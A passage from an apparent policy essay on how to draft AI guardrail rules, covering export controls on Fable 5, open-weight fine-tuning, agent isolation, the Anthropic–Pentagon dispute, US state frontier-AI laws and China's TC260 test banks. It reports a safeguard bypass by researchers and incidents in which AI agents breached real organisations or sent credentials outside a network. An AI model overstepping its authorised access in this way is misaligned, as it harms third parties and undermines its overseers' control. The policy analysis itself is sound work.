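A rule that applied "per model" would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one model and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber as two, although both companies were giving vetted customers a more permissive product. It makes more sense to attach the duty to each configuration on offer, meaning a particular set of weights together with its filters, its access conditions and the place where people use it. The place matters because the same safeguard can have different effects in different products. If OpenAI's monitor pauses an Astra task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops.

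Published test results need the same label. Beside its charts of how well Astra builds exploits, OpenAI notes that the results reflect Daybreak Blue access and "not the default production configuration". Anyone who used these results to assess the ordinary product would badly overestimate what its users can do. Testing only ordinary accounts would likewise underestimate what Daybreak Blue users can do.

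### Why Fable 5 was suspended

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both Claude models. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the government acted because it had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for the researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

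The order required Anthropic to keep out foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users. The safeguards do not explain why everyone lost access, since better filters would not have verified nationality. Anthropic needed an account check, which it lacked for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although the Amazon report concerned only Fable 5.

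Anthropic disputes that the bypass was serious. When it repeated the work with less capable models, several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It says the request fell within the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. If that is right, the researchers bypassed a precautionary block and reached nothing dangerous. This is a company's account of its own product, and the government may have had reasons that Anthropic does not give. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

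Anthropic trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. A requirement needs a date or version number as well as a product name, because a test of Fable 5 on 10 June would not cover the version customers used in July. The government had already approved Mythos 5, the less protected product, on 26 June for a set of US organisations that Anthropic could identify.

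### Apps built on another company's model

The small firm behind the tenants' service probably rents its model from a large provider and puts its own name on the app. If the app tells a tenant to ignore a court summons, each company can blame the other.

The most workable split makes each company responsible for what it controls: the provider for the model's training, its own filters and its account limits, and the app firm for the system prompt, the tools and who may sign up. The app firm also has the policy on legal advice, so it should supply the filter that enforces that policy and measure the filter's errors. The provider cannot reasonably promise an error rate for a rule it has never seen, but it can promise to tell the app firm before it changes the model or a filter, since either change could make the firm's measurements out of date.

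Responsibility for checking identity is harder to divide, because the provider may have vetted the app firm without knowing anything about the firm's users. OpenAI's terms for relaxed cyber access to GPT-5.5 address this by barring an approved organisation from extending that access to outside customers or to "downstream product traffic". The organisation may also test only systems that it owns or has explicit authorisation to test. A security company can therefore give the relaxed model to its own analysts but can't build it into a product for clients. The text of a request may not show whether an analyst or a client typed it, so the company has to keep the two groups' requests separate and hold records that prove it.

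Someone also needs to be responsible for over-blocking. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and didn't have the version for government users. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the episode and quotes Anthropic's evidence that it worked with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. If a contract covers only failures to block harmful content, a customer that can't remove mistaken refusals itself would have no one obliged to fix them.

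Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one. For example, a firm that turns a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants would become a provider. The original provider must then cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out converting the system to high-risk use. A sentence in the terms of service can therefore change what the law requires of each company. A drafter who uses "provider" without defining it may make a firm responsible for a filter it can't alter.

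### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. The developer then has no user accounts to check. The developer may offer a filter alongside the weights, but the user can leave it out. The effects of refusal training are stored in the weights, though a user can weaken them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a fairly small set of examples.

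Researchers have tried to make trained refusals survive fine-tuning. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two published defences and found them much weaker than the original tests had suggested. Small changes to the attack, including to the random order of the training examples, could undo the protection. This limits how far a drafter can rely on such tests, because a developer can honestly report that its safeguard survived fine-tuning, and the next person may still remove it with slightly different settings.

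Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start is a more durable approach, because prompts can't draw out what the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments). The models resisted these attacks more than ten times as well as models with earlier defences added after training, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

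The same models could still use dangerous information when someone placed it in the prompt, so a user with a search tool and the right documents can get around the gap in a model's knowledge. The method is also better suited to preventing harms that depend on specialised knowledge. Writing a letter that tricks a pensioner into sharing her bank details takes only fluent English and some familiarity with banks, and a developer can't remove those from a model and still have a useful product.

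The decision to publish a model's weights can also be a guardrail. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the fine-tuned model still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of that time. This is the right model to test, since an attacker will use an altered version rather than the one released. But the developer has to judge the risk correctly before release, because it can't recall the copies.

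Someone also has to be responsible after a model is released. Many people use downloadable models through a hosting company, which can run filters and check accounts just as OpenAI or Anthropic can, so a duty on hosts would reach those users but not a person who fine-tunes a copy at home. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would not normally inherit the provider's duties, although other laws may apply to what they do with the result.

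No publisher of model weights can meet a clause requiring "filters that users cannot disable", so the clause amounts to a ban on publishing weights. A legislator who wants such a ban should state it explicitly, because otherwise companies will comply on paper by shipping a filter that everyone knows how to switch off.

### Agents and the networks they run on

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task. Its most useful guardrail may be a restriction on the machine it runs on.

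Companies that test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks instruct it to attack a practice target, so a refusal would defeat the purpose of the test. Keeping the exercise from becoming a real attack depends largely on isolating the practice network from other systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If the evaluations were misconfigured, at least part of the fault lay in the test environment, which people had set up.

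OpenAI had a similar failure when agents in one of its cyber evaluations compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it had in production at the time, which the experiment lacked, would have prevented the incident. A duty that covers only products "placed on the market" would not have applied to that experiment. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to add isolation, network controls and more monitoring, and it now considers the risk of unauthorised action by a model during internal development as well as at release.

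Training can reduce the danger. OpenAI afterwards built a test with decoy targets and ran it without cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The improvement is real, but it concerns only the model's tendencies in one simulated setting. A network that blocks all outgoing connections except those on a short list works even if the model behaves badly, and an inspector can check it by trying to connect. Like the action monitors in the earlier theorem, it works only if somebody has listed the permitted actions and there is no way around the control.

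Permissions raise the same issue at work. According to a WIRED investigation summarised in IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*, a contractor connected a personal Claude coding agent to a Pentagon system on an unclassified network. The contractor's credentials reportedly gave the agent administrative access, and over about two months it appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If WIRED's account is correct, the decisive failures were that a personal tool could join the network and that it had administrator rights there, neither of which Anthropic controls.

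The duty for an agent should therefore fall on whoever issues its credentials and runs its network, and it should cover experiments. It might read: "An agent may connect only to addresses on an approved list, using credentials issued for its task, and the operator shall test before each run that all other addresses are blocked."

### Limits that exist only in the contract

A usage policy is mechanically the weakest guardrail because it stops nothing by itself. In 2026, two restrictions in a usage policy led to a national dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

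The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy was already looser than the public one. It permitted work such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a military platform called GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

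Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Defense Department considered the restrictions unnecessary because law and military policy already covered these uses, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Thayer (2026) supports him in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when an essential vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

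The two proposals would often have permitted the same uses. They differ when a use is lawful but Anthropic objects to it, or when the law later changes. What counts as "all lawful uses" changes with the law, and the government has a large say in what the law is. A named prohibition remains in force until both parties agree to change it, which is why Anthropic values it and the government finds it intolerable.

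No software enforced the two prohibitions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically. Claude Gov did have technical measures. Anthropic had trained the model's behaviour, and a monitor recorded a risk score for each prompt. But the monitor could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores or directly observe how the department used the model.

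Anthropic therefore had no independent way to check compliance. A workable check would require the department to keep records and let someone with a security clearance inspect them. The records would differ for the two prohibitions. For autonomous weapons, the inspector would look for a person's logged approval before each use of force. Whether a person gave that approval is a fact about the whole weapon system and may not show up in Claude's output. Mass surveillance could consist of 50,000 queries that each look like routine analysis, so the inspector would have to count the people affected across all of them, and the parties would first have to agree on how many people make surveillance "mass". Compliance with "all lawful uses" would be no easier to verify from outside.

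When Anthropic would not change its restrictions, the government went well beyond ending the contract. In February and March 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The defence department had earlier given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while the same restrictions were in force. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two statutes.

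The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had misapplied one of the statutes. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that any person may "sabotage" a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but wrote that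 the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

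The dispute began over contract terms, but the majority relied heavily on technical measures. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The court also cited past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. One authority may therefore treat a supplier's refusal training as a safeguard while another treats it as a supply risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former officials warned the court that developers can't keep safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Their warning is somewhat broader than the holding, which concerns what the department may exclude from its own supply chain and leaves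 Anthropic free to sell the same model elsewhere. Still, the holding gives a supplier good reason to disclose trained restrictions in the contract and have the customer accept them.

Both rulings stand for now, so the first designation is permanently enjoined and the second remains in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Contractors may not use Anthropic's products in their Defense Department work, but the appeals ruling does not bar those products from the rest of the federal government. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek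 (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

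## Choosing the kind of rule

The requirements drafted so far include performance rules and design rules. A performance rule specifies the result to reach, often as a number. For example, the tenants' service has to keep its mistakes below an agreed share, but may use any method that achieves this. A design rule specifies the measure to install. For example, the operator of an agent has to block every address outside an approved list, even if another method would be just as safe.

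Legislators have two looser options. A management rule requires a company to plan, document and carry out its own risk controls. Under a reasonableness standard, someone, usually a court, decides case by case whether the company's precautions were reasonable or adequate.

### One aim in four drafts

Suppose a legislature wants to stop chatbots from helping anyone make a biological weapon. It could write the duty in any of these ways (the drafts are invented):

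| Kind of rule | Draft |
|---|---|
| Design rule | The provider shall run a classifier trained on biological threats over every request and every answer, and shall block whatever it flags. |
| Performance rule | When the regulator's testers submit 1,000 unpublished requests for help with a biological weapon, the system shall give useful help in no more than five cases. |
| Management rule | Before each release, the provider shall assess whether the system could help someone make a biological weapon, write down the protections it will use, use them, and review them at least once a year. |
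| Reasonableness standard | The provider shall not release a system that creates an unreasonable risk of helping someone make a biological weapon. |

An inspector could check the design rule in an afternoon by opening the live service's configuration, sending a few test messages and looking in the logs for the classifier's results. But a firm could pass with a classifier that understands only English, or one whose blocking threshold is so high that it hardly ever blocks anything. The draft would also become outdated as methods change, because it writes one technique into law. OpenAI's two-tier filtering, in which a fast classifier selects the conversations that a slower one examines, might already break it. A developer that had kept threat-related text out of its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, would still have to install the classifier.

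Under the performance rule, a firm can use any method that works, including better ones as they appear, because the inspector only runs the test and counts the useful answers. But a firm can also pass by training its system on requests that resemble the regulator's, without making it safer against anything else. It can even pass by refusing every question about microbes, because the draft sets no limit on over-blocking. Once attackers find a new jailbreak, five failures in 1,000 on last year's requests is weak evidence that a system is safe, so the regulator has to keep paying people to write new requests. China already uses numerical pass marks in a national standard for generative AI.

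Under the management rule, the inspector compares the firm's plan with its records to check, for example, that the assessment took place before the release and that the filter described in the plan is running. She can find that the firm broke its plan, but she has no basis for finding the plan too weak, because the draft sets no minimum. A firm could therefore test for danger with easy questions, promise only the protections it already has, and pass every inspection. This rule is easier to keep current than the first two, since the firm can rewrite its plan in a week when a new attack appears, but the firm can just as quickly remove a protection from the plan when it becomes expensive.

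The reasonableness standard gives the inspector no checklist. She would have to know what the firm had learned about the model's abilities, what further protections would have cost, what competitors were doing and how many legitimate biologists would have lost a useful tool. A firm could prepare for her by collecting favourable expert opinions, or by copying its competitors' weak protections and pointing to them. The wording never needs amending, because people can come to expect a precaution in 2026 that was unusual in 2023. However, nobody can say on a given day what the standard requires. A lawsuit would eventually help to clarify this, but it might follow an attack with a biological weapon.

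### The case for leashes

Coglianese and Crum argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that regulators should rely mainly on management rules. They call both design rules and performance rules guardrails, because both fix in advance what a technology must do or achieve. A regulator can write such a rule only if it already knows the right design or outcome. That is feasible for a fairly stable class of products whose problems have well-understood causes, but Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is not such a class.

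AI is used to recommend films, drive cars and look for tumours, and people keep finding new uses for general-purpose models. Even models built for the same task can behave differently because of their structure, data or training settings. Because AI varies so much, changes quickly and is better understood by developers than by regulators, a fixed rule may not prevent the harm it was written to address. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a ban on using race as a variable. A model can still discriminate through zip codes that correlate with race, and the ban may even keep developers from finding and correcting the problem. They also argue that fixed rules, even when they work, block untried approaches that might have been useful.

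They also object to the metaphor because a highway barrier protects drivers without anyone attending to it, while AI needs continuing attention. They prefer the image of a dog on a leash, which can explore a little because a person is holding the other end. Under this kind of rule, a firm would document what its system is for, identify how it could fail, act on what it found, check the results and repeat the process. The law could also require red-teaming, a channel for reporting incidents (they cite the US aviation regulator's anonymous reporting system) and access for regulators to the firm's files. The requirements should be stricter for a more dangerous system or one with a bad record, and the strictest could include a regulator's approval of the firm's plan.

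The cited evidence comes from other industries. One study found lower toxic air pollution in US states that required factories to write pollution-prevention plans. Another found fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to identify and control hazards in their processes.

They concede that an AI-assisted car brake can reasonably face the same performance test as any other brake. They also accept that a law could require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm himself, and that such targeted rules can exist alongside a management rule. They acknowledge that firms may only "go through the motions" when producing plans, and conclude that some kind of auditing will be necessary.

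The claim about flexibility holds up well. In June 2026 Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and resumed sales within three weeks of the government's order, faster than any legislature could have rewritten a design rule.

The evidence from other industries transfers less well to biological weapons. Regulators can measure toxic emissions and count cases of food poisoning, so they can eventually tell whether the plans worked. But a developer with an excellent plan and one with a worthless plan would both report zero biological attacks this year, so regulators couldn't tell from that which plan worked. Also, the food study concerned the US rule for fruit and vegetable juice, which requires processors to cut the most resistant dangerous germ in their juice at least 100,000-fold. So part of the evidence for flexible plans comes from an industry where the plan had to meet a fixed minimum.

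Their argument from variety is strong against a single set of tests for all AI, but it also weakens when the aim is narrow. Helping with a biological weapon is one harm, and only a limited number of developers build models that might do it. This case looks more like their crisis line example than like AI as a whole, although a test would still have to separate weapons work from ordinary biology.

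Coglianese and Crum's own account of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how little safety human oversight can guarantee. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her but could not identify her. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. But the car already had a person whose job was to take over, which would have satisfied a rule requiring "human oversight", and she was allegedly watching television on her phone.

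A management rule can let either the regulator or each company decide how demanding the required measures should be. Coglianese and Crum leave that decision to the regulator, while the American laws on advanced models have mostly left it to the companies.

### What legislators have written

| Text | Operative words | Kind of rule | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | No release at an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Mainly a reasonableness standard | Never law; the governor vetoed it in 2024 |
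| California SB 53 | "Write, implement, comply with" a framework | Management rule | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as first signed | No deployment at an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Mainly a reasonableness standard | Gone; an amendment replaced it in March 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | "Write, implement, comply with" a framework | Management rule | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
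| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Proceed only if systemic risks are "acceptable" | Management rule with some outside judgement | Open for companies to sign since 2025; the EU duties behind it are in force |
| Australia's ten guardrails | "A risk management process to identify and mitigate risks" | Mostly management rules | Never law; the government dropped the plan in 2025 |

SB 1047 combined three of the four kinds of rule. It would have forbidden developers to release a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have required a management rule, a written safety protocol, and a design rule, the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". An inspector could have checked the shutdown ability by watching a company switch off its own servers. But the duty covered only copies under the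 developer's control, so it would not have stopped copies that people had already downloaded.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 followed a year later. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter version.

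SB 53's main duty applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenues above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the statute's name for a safety framework. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, including a model giving "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California SB 53* (2025).

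SB 53 lists ten topics, and a developer's framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each. One topic is reviewing, before release, whether protections are adequate. The developer must therefore explain how it conducts this review, but no clause forbids it to release a model whose protections it has found inadequate. The phrase "due care" does appear in the legislature's opening statement of its intentions, but it creates no duty there.

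Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that this gap would let a company lawfully announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". That probably overstates the case. The statute defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the Attorney General could argue that a statement like this is not a framework. The Attorney General would find it much harder to challenge a thin set of protocols.

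The group has a stronger case when it complains that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. An earlier committee version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Late amendments, listed in a California Legislature analysis, also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered by the framework duty, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The state will publish little about how the law is working. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

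New York started with a stricter text. An early version of the State Senate bill that became the RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The ban was still in the version that Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) describes, and in the Act signed on 19 December 2025, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) summarises. Americans for Responsible Innovation had favoured this bill as a template because it would give the public recourse against a company that failed to protect them.

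Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed with the legislature to change the Act when she signed it. Her signing memorandum objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair objection to a reasonableness standard, because "unreasonable" gives engineers no number to aim for. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repealed the deployment ban rather than replacing "unreasonable" with a more precise term. It substituted a duty like California's, under which each company supplies the specifics.

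The amended Act is a little stricter than SB 53. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten topics. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Under both laws, a model's help counts if it would "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. This test is broader than the earlier New York wording, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

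New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services power to write rules "as needed". The office might use this power to define what a detailed framework must contain. A rule requiring every developer to meet a set safety level would be easier to challenge, because the office may only write rules that implement the Act, and the additions the Act names concern reporting and publication. Federal policy could remove both states' laws. DWT warned in April 2026 that they could be "prime targets" for the Trump administration's campaign against state regulation of AI.

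The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, also begins with a framework that each company writes. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models and requires every signatory to assess risks including biological weapons. The company defines and justifies measurable levels of risk, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if it finds the risks acceptable by those criteria. The company's protections must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure".

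The company still writes its own criteria, but the Commission's AI Office receives the framework and can question it. Signing the code is voluntary and is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, but the Act requires providers of such models to assess and mitigate systemic risks whether or not they sign. A company could therefore break the law while following its own framework if the criteria were far too weak. The duty has applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power for four months, which is too short a time to tell how hard it will press companies on their criteria.

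The word "guardrail" indicates little about the kind of rule, as Australia's proposal shows. In September 2024 the government proposed ten "mandatory guardrails" for high-risk uses of AI and for general-purpose models. They included an accountability process, a risk management process, testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for affected people to challenge decisions. Nearly all were management rules, which Coglianese and Crum would call leashes. None stated how safe a system had to be, although the tenth would have made companies demonstrate and certify their compliance. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an economic advisory body, urged the government to pause the plan until it had looked for gaps in existing law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI safety institute.

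### When a company rewrites its own standard

Anthropic unintentionally tested the Californian approach within two months of its taking effect, when it revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy dates from 2023 and had committed Anthropic to pausing development of more powerful models if its protections fell behind their abilities. Version 3.0, effective from 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

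Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that a single company may be unable to achieve some of the protections Anthropic had planned for later models, such as security against the most capable state hackers. It replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

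Critics replied that a promise to pause matters most when a company is under pressure from rivals, which is when the new policy gives way. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read an early draft. He welcomed the risk reports but worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Three months earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned that a company could discard a commitment under SB 53 "simply by publishing an updated policy".

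Suppose that in March 2026 Anthropic had trained a model that its old policy would have prohibited. California's Attorney General could have asked whether the company had published the new policy and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days, but the statute doesn't require the justification to be good. He could have sued if Anthropic had broken a promise that was still in the new policy, such as the promise of regular risk reports, or had made a materially false statement about how it managed catastrophic risk. If Anthropic had breached the old commitment in January, while it was still company policy, he might have had a case about that breach, but he could not have made the company keep the commitment in March.

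Even the January case would have been uncertain. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so it could have argued that the pause commitment was never part of the framework the state enforces. The Attorney General could have answered that the statute defines a framework by its content, and that a policy for managing catastrophic risks meets that definition whatever it is called. The statute's wording does not settle who would be right. A drafter can avoid the dispute by making the duty cover every published commitment on the subject.

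A company may not need to rewrite its framework to relax a protection. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions include a public acknowledgement and an assessment that overall risk would not rise meaningfully. If OpenAI met those conditions and relaxed a protection, it would still be complying with its framework, so the state would have nothing to enforce under SB 53.

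The law also gives companies an incentive to promise less, because they can be penalized for breaking a published commitment, and a breach is harder to prove when the commitment is vague. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for its rewrite, and the penalties are small enough that reputation may matter more. Still, a cautious lawyer reviewing a draft framework would have good grounds to replace "we will pause" with "we will consider whether to pause".

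Anthropic's own explanation strongly supports a common minimum. If stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, a company won't keep its own promise under pressure, and a law that enforces each company's separate promises does little to help. A rule that set the same limit for all companies would remove at least part of that pressure.

### A minimum that the company cannot rewrite

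For the biological weapons example, a drafter could keep the management rule and add three sentences:

"The provider may strengthen a protection at any time. It may weaken or remove one only if it sent the regulator its reasons at least 60 days earlier and the regulator has not objected. The provider shall not release a system that fails the regulator's test for help with biological weapons, even if its framework permits the release."

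The first sentence keeps the flexibility that Coglianese and Crum want, so a company can respond to a new jailbreak the same afternoon. The second gives someone outside the company a say when the company lowers its own standards, which SB 53 does not do. The third is a performance rule that applies to every provider in the market, including one whose framework is nearly empty.

This rule has drawbacks. The regulator needs staff who understand both the models and the biology, but such people are scarce and can earn more at the companies. A company might also hesitate to try an experimental filter if it needed permission to remove the filter later, so the rule should exempt protections labelled as trials for the first few months of their use. The rule wouldn't cover developers abroad that don't offer their models in the market, and they could still put pressure on the developers it does cover.

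The third sentence also requires the regulator to choose the test questions and decide how many useful answers make a system fail. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require neither decision.

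## Setting a pass mark in numbers

China has made both decisions, for a much wider range of harms than biological weapons. Article 17 of its 2023 rules on generative AI requires some public services to undergo a security assessment. In February 2024 a national standards committee, TC260, published a test for this assessment, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the document as a clear standard for the assessment. Its successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), is a full national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025.

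### The Chinese question banks

Under both documents, the provider writes two banks of questions to test refusals. The first holds questions that the model should refuse, and the second holds questions, many on sensitive subjects, that it should answer. A larger third bank tests whether the model's answers contain anything on a list of 31 risks. The current numbers are:

| | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer | Test of content |
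|---|---|---|---|
| Size of bank | At least 500 | At least 500 | At least 2,000 |
| Coverage | 17 risks, at least 20 questions each | At least 20 questions on each listed topic | All 31 risks, at least 50 or 20 questions each |
| Random sample | At least 300 | At least 300 | At least 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software |
| Pass mark | Model refuses at least 95% | Model refuses at most 5% | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |

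A model that refused every question would score 100% on the first bank but fail the second. The Chinese test therefore limits over-blocking, which the draft for biological weapons did not do.

The 95% and 5% marks were requirements in the 2024 document, and people often report them as such. The 2025 standard moves both to an appendix marked "for Reference", as the results an assessor should expect. Its main text sets only the 90% mark, and otherwise tells providers to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer the rest. The T in GB/T means the whole standard is recommended rather than compulsory. But officials can use it as a reference when they review a service, so a provider would be unwise to ignore the appendix. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the Standardization Administration of China's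 text, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are in a fiercely competitive industry with rapid releases.

Many of the categories are political. The 17 risks in the first bank consist of nine kinds of discrimination and eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values". The latter include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, alongside terrorism, pornography and "false and harmful information". The second bank must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a model therefore has to answer many political questions, and the content test counts an answer that harms the national image as a failure.

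A good score therefore partly measures how well a model follows state censorship. Another country could use the same method but would need different questions, since none of the 31 risks names biological weapons or malware. TC260 told providers to pay attention to both but didn't require any test questions about them.

The provider also runs the test, or hires someone to run it. Under the 2024 document, an in-house report needs the signatures of the company's legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment. Missing a mark does not automatically keep a service off the market. The provider explains the failure and what it plans to do about it, and the report concludes that the service "partially" meets the requirements.

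Since the provider writes the test questions, it can train the model on them. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but doesn't require new questions for the retest. Both documents call for monthly updates to the banks, which help only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

### What 300 questions can show

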